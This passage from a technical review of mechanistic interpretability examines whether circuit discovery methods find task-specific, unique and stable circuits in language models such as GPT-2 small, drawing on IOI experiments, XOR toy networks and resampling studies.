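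The MLP layers in GPT-2 small behave similarly on IOI. The model fails at the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed, but Wang and colleagues found that it can still do the task when only one of them is removed.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a smaller problem for circuit discovery than it seems. Finding a circuit requires knowing only whether a part matters, and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that losing a fraction of their measured effect rarely changes which parts are identified. In the example above, A still shows a loss of 0.9. The argument fails where repair is nearly complete, which they acknowledge can happen on narrow tasks. The name movers are close to this case, with a drop of only 5%. Wang and colleagues had found those heads by changing only their direct influence on the logits, so later attention heads could not respond.

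### What noising and denoising each find

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call resampling ablation noising, and call the opposite, putting clean signals into a corrupted run, denoising. They warn that the two are not mirror images. In their example, a component C produces the output from the signals of A and B:

| How C works | Noising only A or only B | Denoising only A or only B |
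|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| C needs either A or B | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

If C needs both signals, corrupting one breaks the behaviour, but repairing one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, repairing one restores the behaviour, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. Noising therefore finds parts that depend on each other, such as an early head and a later head that uses its output, while denoising finds parallel parts, such as name movers and their backups.

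A denoising experiment can succeed by patching one part of a circuit even when the behavior depends heavily on other parts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron promotes "Prize" when both words are present. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising reveals only the neuron, because the neuron's clean signal was computed in a run where the head and both words were also clean.

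Even using both methods on one part at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose C works if it receives signals from both A and B, or from both D and E. Corrupting any one of the four doesn't stop C from working, because the other pair is intact. When all four are corrupted, repairing any one doesn't restore C, because its partner is still corrupted. Researchers would have to patch parts in groups to discover that any of the four matters.

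### Do different tasks have different circuits?

Even if knocking out a circuit destroys an ability, that may be weak evidence that the ability is located there, because removing the same parts might destroy every other ability too. Li and Subramani tested this on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

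They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and with RelP, a similar method that uses a modified gradient. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of nodes as a circuit. The task's circuit contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes ("components"), and once with individual MLP neurons.

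They then replaced the outputs of each task's circuit with zeros and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. To find out whether the circuit mattered more than other parts, they compared it with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers, drawn from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

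For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does. In the results below, reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

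| Nodes and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits from EAP-IG are consistent across prompts, and removing them does far more damage than removing random parts, but they are barely specific to their tasks. On average, removing another task's circuit damages performance on a task almost exactly as much as removing its own circuit. The component circuits from RelP are slightly more specific, but removing them does little more damage than removing random parts.

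The neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons hurts performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recur across prompts are only a small fraction of the circuit for any one prompt. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI didn't reduce IOI accuracy at all. These circuits also exclude attention heads, so they can't describe how information moves between words.

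The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on the circuits. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A large overlap between two of these circuits would therefore be better evidence that they came from the same method than that they were for the same task.

High reuse doesn't show that a circuit has captured a mechanism for the task, either. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training, using checkpoints its developers had released. Component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and declined after that, while accuracy stayed near chance on most tasks until the final stage. A method can evidently return the same components across prompts before the model performs the task well.

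### Shared machinery

The simplest explanation for the lack of specificity is that component circuits consist largely of MLP layers that every task needs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components contains about 23 nodes. Almost all the nodes EAP-IG selected were MLP layers. If two circuits each contained 23 of the 26 MLP layers, chosen at random, their expected overlap would be about 0.79. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

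The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads but have the same problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt's circuit contains on average at least 17 of the 28 MLP layers for every task, and all 28 for addition. Replacing so many layers with zeros would probably ruin almost any ability, so the test has little chance of detecting an ability that is specific to one task.

Li and Subramani suggest that these layers may do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a usable form. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads that also seem to have general roles. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and another attends to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI sentences.

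On this view, an explanation of how a model does a task can reasonably omit the shared layers, just as an explanation of how a calculator adds can omit the battery. The published IOI circuit similarly lists only attention heads. But the claim then becomes that the circuit does the task only with help from components outside it, and the circuit looks small partly because the description omits those components.

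If shared layers are the only problem, the remaining parts of each circuit should be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this by comparing the circuits in pairs and ablating the parts found in only one of the two. They included only parts that appeared on every prompt. Only addition passed. It lost 95% of its accuracy when they removed the parts exclusive to its circuit, compared with 25% for the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and the colour questions, it did little more damage than removing random parts.

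These failures may have causes other than a lack of specific parts. The models were often close to chance on Boolean logic, so they had little accuracy to lose. Backup heads could hide the importance of IOI's exclusive parts, as they did with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive parts might be noise from the discovery method, or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

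They also point out that specificity may be the wrong thing to expect, because training may favour general operations that a model uses for many tasks, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the prompt. The shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake. This is a reasonable view of how models work, but accepting it means giving up the idea that each ability has its own circuit.

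### Finer units and a closer baseline

Two tasks may share a head or an MLP layer without sharing a computation, and smaller units could separate them. The neuron results support this, although they also show that consistency can fall as specificity rises. A preliminary check on Gemma 2 2B with learned features showed the same trade-off.

The ablation baseline matters too, since zero ablation also removes whatever a layer contributes to processing text in general. When Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead, the specificity gap for EAP-IG components rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. But a mean over many prompts keeps much less of that contribution than activations from a closely matched prompt would, and they did not try resampling from such a prompt.

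Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used both edges and matched prompts. Their question came from neuroscience, where studies have found that people with severe grammatical impairments can still do arithmetic. They compared ten tasks in five models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters:

- arithmetic in digits, such as 2 * 1 + 3, the same problems in words, and school maths problems;
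- converting an expression from digits to words, or the reverse, without calculating it;
- identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, and a similar task about the structure of a short sentence;
- choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category that a word belongs to.

For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs of prompts and kept the top 2.5%. They then ran each task with only another task's edges carrying clean signals, and scored the result on a scale where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the full model.

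The arithmetic circuit did not depend much on notation. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for problems in digits scored 0.53 on problems in words, close to the 0.57 scored by the circuit for those problems. The circuits for the two structure tasks had little in common. The circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, and the one for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.69 and 0.57 for the tasks' own circuits. Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

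Their detailed scores for Qwen3-8B support a more limited conclusion:

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Verb agreement | "He" or "she" | Word categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Word categories | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is nearly useless for the linguistic tasks, but the linguistic circuits restore some arithmetic performance. The word-category circuit does about half as well on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit, but only 6% as well on verb agreement as the verb-agreement circuit. The circuits in this model therefore don't divide neatly into language and arithmetic. The separation was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the same three linguistic circuits scored at most 0.09 on arithmetic.

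Circuit size explains some of the transfer between tasks. The circuit for writing out an expression in words scored 0.48 on arithmetic, close to the 0.60 of arithmetic's own circuit, even though writing out an expression requires no calculation. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the circuits for converting expressions transferred less well to other tasks. The circuits fixed at 2.5% of edges had probably included edges that the conversion didn't need.

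These results don't contradict Li and Subramani's, because the two studies tested different things. Kisako and colleagues measured how much performance a circuit could restore when they ablated everything else. They didn't ablate the arithmetic circuit to see whether the model could still do grammar tasks. Two circuits that can't do each other's tasks may still depend on some of the same edges, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that several tasks rely heavily on a small set of shared edges. If so, removing those edges could damage both arithmetic and grammar.

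## Is there only one circuit for a task?

Researchers who knock out a circuit usually assume that the task has only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that published work refers to "the circuit" for a behaviour without stating this assumption. They make the assumption precise with a term from statistics, identifiability. A set of criteria is identifiable if only one explanation can satisfy all of them.

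Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one describes attention heads and the other describes single neurons. Méloux and colleagues therefore count explanations as conflicting only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way. Such explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

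### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can check every subgraph of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues checked every subgraph of a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron, with 18 connections. They ran each subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 subgraphs computed XOR perfectly.

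They then looked for explanations of what the neurons in each of these 85 circuits do. An explanation gives every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. It is valid if the gates' outputs match these 0s and 1s on every input. The circuits had 45,543 valid explanations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

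Some of these explanations barely conflict. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 explanations of one five-neuron circuit. Two of the 24 differ only in whether a certain neuron computes OR or copies its first input. Those gates give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. That never happens here, because the first input is the NAND of the network's inputs (0 only if both are 1) and the second is their NOR (1 only if both are 0). The two explanations therefore give every neuron the same value on every network input. If we count explanations that match in this way as one, the 24 reduce to six.

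The other differences are real but come partly from using binary gates. A first-layer neuron in this circuit seems to have three levels of activation, depending on whether zero, one or two network inputs are 1. It computes NAND if the threshold is on one side of the middle level, and NOR if it is on the other. If the explanation allowed three values, we wouldn't have to choose between NAND and NOR.

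### Do larger networks have fewer explanations?

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations for how they compute XOR. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, while the number of possible subsets of connections rose from about a thousand to about a trillion. No network had exactly one explanation. The counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

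When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but showed no clear change beyond four. Language models perform many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity than an XOR network, but they also have far more subgraphs.

Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these becomes a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with all the earlier layers. But the earlier layers have 117,120 connections and the last ones only 21, so circuits built this way share over 99.9% of their connections. They are therefore much weaker evidence against uniqueness than the XOR result.

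Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so multiple explanations can meet the criteria even when training has built no mechanism. They accept that transformers may behave differently from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

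In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched mainly for sheaves, their term for subgraphs that can do a task when everything outside them is set to zero.

Their search method, DiscoGP, comes from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. Like Edge Pruning, it learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Its training objective favors subgraphs that give the model's answer, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model performing at chance. Yu and colleagues prefer zero ablation because patched signals can retain traces of the original prompt, which may help the circuit do the task. When they used zero ablation to test circuits found by earlier methods, performance fell to nearly random.

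Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges. If $R$ is the set of edges from earlier searches, $|E|$ the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search becomes more likely to keep edge $e$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The search can still reuse an edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

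For IOI, this produced two subgraphs, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, an overlap of 4.1%. Neither is preferable on accuracy, size or the complement's performance, so these criteria do not identify a unique circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. On the Docstring task and a set of grammar tasks, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and the subgraphs were at least 91% accurate. Searches in Pythia-160M also produced varied subgraphs, though those for IOI were only about 80% accurate.

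A and B differ much less in their nodes than in their edges. Each contains about 70% of the model's nodes, so they are small only in their number of edges. Their overlap in nodes is 64.2%, and they mostly connect the same heads and MLP layers in different ways. For Docstring, the overlap in nodes is 93%.

### The overlap expected by chance

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to what chance would produce. Their own numbers allow a check. The subgraphs' sizes and densities imply a graph of about 32,500 edges. If A and B were independent random sets of edges, the expected number of shared edges would be

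$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32{,}500} \approx 46$$

A and B overlap by 1.9%, which is about twice as many shared edges as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. The standard deviation is only about 6.5 edges, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Searches without the penalty overlap far more than searches with it. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches of each kind for IOI and listed the results in order. The table compares the number of edges these searches share with the number expected from random sets of the same sizes.

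| Subgraphs | Edges in each | Shared by all | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, with penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| First two without penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |
| All 20 without penalty | 987 on average | 20 | Practically 0 |
| All 20 with penalty | 929 on average | 11 | Practically 0 |

If the 20 searches without the penalty were independent, the expected number of edges shared by all of them would be $32{,}500 \times 0.0304^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. They share 20, which is far more. Chen and colleagues treat this small intersection as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core, but an intersection of 20 sets shrinks quickly even when the sets are quite similar.

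The union of the subgraphs also suggests that the searches draw different selections from a limited pool of edges. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 15,000 edges, but the 20 unpenalised subgraphs covered only 6,560. Of the 805 edges in the last subgraph, 723 had already appeared in at least one of the other 19. Even with the penalty, only 141 of the 824 edges in the last subgraph were new.

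The excess overlap shows that the subgraphs are far from independent, but it doesn't prove that the shared edges contain an IOI mechanism. A uniform random set is a crude baseline, since a working subgraph must connect the input to the output and some edges may be useful for almost any task.

The 4.1% is also low for searches with the penalty. In the series of 20, the first two subgraphs had an overlap of 12.9%.

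### Does the model use both?

Besides saying that A and B can each do the task, Chen and colleagues argue that both are active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads behind self-repair, which take over only after an ablation. Their knock-out results count against this. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with everything that is in neither subgraph, yet the model then chooses the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly below chance. If B were a separate working route to the answer, it should have kept accuracy high.

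B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the two are not independent. Or B may work only when the rest of the model is ablated, and then its success in isolation is weak evidence about the intact model.

The search also can't return independent routes as separate circuits, because it rewards a subgraph if the rest of the model fails without it. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits, neither circuit would meet this requirement alone, so the search would have to return both together.

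The knock-out also uses zero ablation, which Hanna and colleagues warn can break a model even when the removed parts are unimportant. Some of the damage from removing A may be of this kind, in which case the poor performance of A's complement is weak evidence that A contains the ability.

### Results for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning

Chen and colleagues also tested three standard discovery methods, which gave different circuits after changes that shouldn't matter. These results are weaker evidence against there being only one circuit for a task than they first appear.

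ACDC examines the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbers have no meaning. Changing this order changed its IOI circuits. With resampling ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run, so about half of a typical circuit didn't depend on the order. With zero ablation, the circuits had 2,195 edges on average but shared only 302, and their accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 90.75% for resampling ablation.

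EAP gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. The more edges Chen and colleagues kept, the less the circuits overlapped. EAP's circuits also performed poorly on IOI, so they may differ only because there are many ways to choose a bad circuit.

The Edge Pruning results are the most informative because Chen and colleagues varied what the circuit had to match. The original method uses KL divergence to match the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token to the model's. They compared this with a loss that depends only on the task's answer.

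| Task | What the circuit must match | Average edges | Edges in every run | Lowest overlap of any pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 320 | 35 | 0.064 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 499 | 226 | 0.340 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 1,749 | 329 | 0.109 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 3,428 | 1,570 | 0.344 | 88.25% |

Chen and colleagues think the higher overlap only looks like stability, and that it comes from edges that preserve the model's general output rather than do the task. Yu and colleagues similarly object that KL divergence penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. This concern is fair, particularly for Docstring, where the circuits are large and less accurate.

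But identifiability depends on the criteria, and a stricter criterion should leave fewer candidates. Choosing between two names is a very weak requirement, because a circuit passes if it makes "Mary" slightly more likely than "John", even if it assigns both names a very low probability. Matching the full distribution also requires the circuit to reproduce the probabilities the model assigns. For IOI, this raises the lowest overlap between circuits to 0.340, more than 40 times the level expected by chance for circuits of that size. Circuits with that overlap still differ substantially, so the stricter criterion doesn't make the circuit unique.

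### Three edges that can do IOI

Chen and colleagues next asked whether the edges common to their IOI subgraphs form an essential core. A core of 11 edges produced the right name in over 90% of sentences. They tried the smaller subgraphs within it and found one with only three edges that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7 (the information the head copies from the positions it attends to), and then to the output.

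The three-edge subgraph uses only one head, 10.7, so it must get the right answer from that head. This is surprising because in Wang and colleagues' circuit, 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what this head does across ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, this behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

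They also studied the path that Chen and colleagues later isolated, which runs from a token through the first MLP layer and the values of head 10.7 to the logits. This path lowers the score of almost any token that the head attends to. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most.

In the three-edge subgraph, the head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt. Every position then looks the same to the head, so it attends to all of them equally. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so "John" gets twice as much attention and roughly twice as much suppression. If full attention to a name lowers its logit by $c$, and the sentence has $n$ tokens, the logit difference is roughly

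$$\Big(-\frac{c_{\text{Mary}}}{n}\Big) - \Big(-\frac{2\,c_{\text{John}}}{n}\Big) = \frac{2\,c_{\text{John}} - c_{\text{Mary}}}{n}$$

This is positive unless the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". The formula leaves out the effect that attending to one word has on the scores of others, but it explains how such a small subgraph can be right most of the time. The subgraph lowers the score of whichever name occurs more often, rather than raising the score of the right name.

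The intact model uses head 10.7 in the opposite way. The name movers have already raised the score of "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues found that on IOI the name movers entirely control the negative heads in this way, and masking removes that control. GPT-2 small therefore does tend to suppress attended words, but the even attention that turns this tendency into a method for IOI comes from the masking.

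This account of the subgraph is an inference from the two sets of results, and a simple experiment could test it. If a sentence mentions each name twice, the subgraph should do little better than chance. If it mentions "Mary" three times and "John" twice, the subgraph should usually choose "John". Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small itself still usually prefers the right name on such sentences.

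### Are the three edges essential?

Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the full model, one or more at a time:

| Edges removed | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The edges form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks the whole path, and the results therefore also show that the model doesn't need this path. This fits the role of head 10.7, which opposes the right answer in the intact model.

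The collapse after a second removal is much harder to explain. Once one edge is gone, the path already does nothing, so cutting it again should have no effect. The damage would have to come through other routes, such as the head's influence on later layers, or from a measurement error. The scores of about 31% are also well below chance, so the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. An edge-by-edge record of what changes in the later layers would help explain the collapse.

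Removing the three edges from the IOI subgraphs that the search found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the search could not use these edges, it no longer found any subgraph with more than 80% accuracy. The many subgraphs for IOI therefore differ in most of their edges but depend on the same short path. This is close to the common core that Chen and colleagues argue doesn't exist.

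They reply that the core is essential only if one treats IOI as a single task. When they searched separately on the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, they found accurate subgraphs that each contained less than 3.5% of the model's edges and none of the three edges.

But splitting the task makes it easier. The right answer is the first name in every ABBA sentence and the second in every BABA sentence, so a subgraph for one order can succeed by always outputting the name in a certain position, without detecting which name occurs twice. On the mixed task, that rule gives the right answer only half the time. Running each subgraph on the other name order would show whether it relies on position, since a subgraph that does would consistently output the wrong name.

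Rai and colleagues' BABA circuit also worked on ABBA sentences, so their results support treating the two orders as one task for this model, although splitting a task can be reasonable in other cases.

### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's outputs, so running a circuit means adding up its edges' contributions. Two circuits then behave alike if their sums are nearly equal.

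Let $s$ be the number of edges in a circuit, $B$ the largest contribution any edge can make to an output, and $D$ the number of outputs to match, counted over all the test prompts. Every sum lies between $-sB$ and $sB$ on each output. If we divide this range into intervals of width $\delta$, the possible combinations of outputs fall into at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

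cells. A graph with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell, and their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. To guarantee that two such circuits also have little overlap, the average number of circuits per cell must exceed the number that overlap heavily with any given circuit:

$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau$$

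Here $V_\tau$ is an upper bound on the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit exceeds $\tau$. If a circuit's logits differ from the model's by less than half the gap between the logits of the model's top two answers, the circuit must give the same answer as the model.

Chen and colleagues' counting argument shows that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both may still disagree with the model. To show that they agree with the model, the proof assumes that their logits are already close to the model's. The main theorem also assumes that a pair of low-overlap edge sets with matching contributions exists, and relies on the counting condition to supply one.

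That condition is very hard to meet. In the proof, each attention head and MLP layer contributes one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. Each of the $D$ outputs has at least two intervals, so there are at least $2^D$ cells. The guarantee therefore fails once $D$ reaches 156, which takes 156 prompts with one logit difference each. Matching the logits for the whole vocabulary would exceed the limit on a single prompt.

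Even with the roughly 32,500 edges from the experiments, the condition holds for only about 26 outputs if the circuits have 1,000 edges, the permitted overlap is 10%, and $\delta$ equals the largest contribution of any edge. Circuits with low overlap can still exist when the condition fails, as A and B show, but this argument doesn't explain why.

The assumption that an edge's contribution stays fixed regardless of which other edges are present is also doubtful when a search removes 96% or more of the edges. Head 10.7 is a counterexample, because its direct contribution to the logit difference is negative in the intact model but must be positive on most sentences in the three-edge subgraph, where nothing else reaches the output.

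Even if the argument worked, it would show only that some of the very large number of subgraphs give the right answers because their contributions happen to add up correctly, not that the model has many mechanisms. A search that optimises over all subgraphs could find these coincidences as easily as it finds the computation the model performs.

### A circuit that can do the task, or the one that does

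The uniqueness claim fails if it means that only one small subgraph can do the task. A and B are both perfect on IOI, and the XOR network has 85 perfect circuits. Finding a small, accurate circuit therefore doesn't justify calling it *the* circuit for that task. This holds even if two sets of edges carry out the same computation, because the circuit hypothesis is usually stated in terms of particular components and connections.

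A subgraph that can do a task may not be the one the model uses, so finding many such subgraphs doesn't show that the intact model uses many circuits. Comparing signals inside a subgraph with those in the ordinary run often reveals the difference. In the three-edge subgraph, for example, head 10.7 must attend equally to every token, while in the intact model it favours "Mary". The pruned pronoun circuit from the work on weight-sparse models showed the same kind of mismatch, since its attention head no longer picked out the name.

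Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. One could likewise accept several explanations of a model as long as each one predicts its behaviour and helps people control it. They argue that size wouldn't settle which explanation to prefer, because a difference of one node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

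This pragmatic standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the three-edge subgraph explained IOI, GPT-2 small should get worse at the task without head 10.7's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing this effect with the head's signal from a sentence with other names instead raises the logit difference. The subgraph is small and usually gives the right answer, but it leads to the wrong prediction about an intervention on its only attention head.

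## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two searches can return different circuits for the same task because the search is unreliable, because the model has more than one mechanism, or because the circuits are different selections of edges from a single mechanism. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test whether a discovery method returns the same edges each time, and then whether circuits with different edges compute the answer in the same way. Measuring the overlap between circuits helps answer only the first question.

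### How much the edges change

Because most discovery methods average edge scores over a set of prompts, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. For a prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$, the exact score of edge $e$ is the change in the task metric $Y$ when that edge alone carries its corrupted signal $z_e(x')$:

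$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, z_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, z_e(x)\big)$$

They computed these exact scores in GPT-2 small for individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, so an edge can matter much more on one sentence than on another. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but the cutoff means that a tiny change in an edge's average can still move it into or out of the circuit.

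To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each.

| Model | Task | Mean overlap | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
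| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, while *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for formal guarantees. Only GPT-2 small's verb-agreement circuit meets their threshold, and in their comparison of settings it consists of a single edge. That circuit is perfectly stable but not unique, since a variant of EAP-IG found a 21-edge circuit that is about as accurate and doesn't contain that edge.

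The Llama results are weaker evidence of instability than they look. In the same comparison, the IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs disagreed with the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Even if two seven-edge circuits share five edges, their overlap is only 5/9, or 0.56. Circuits that fail at a task are also little evidence of whether successful circuits are stable. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, with about 20 edges, is a fairer test. At that size, an overlap of 0.67 means that two circuits share 16 edges.

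Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did. Across the five model-task combinations that went through every test, the mean overlap was 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording. But the circuits also differed in quality. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under resampling and 16% under paraphrasing, so something besides the wording probably changed.

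Varying several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only four edges appeared in more than 80% of them. But just 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches selected different edges from the same small pool.

Better methods can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs the same weight, even though an edge's signal may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how much the signal $a$ actually changed:

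$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, this method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, at similar faithfulness.

Circuits still differed between wordings. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant algorithms for the same task, but their conclusion rests mainly on circuit overlap, which can be misleading.

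### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how misleading differences between circuits can be, using a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The words come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training data, or from a mix of the bands in a control condition. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

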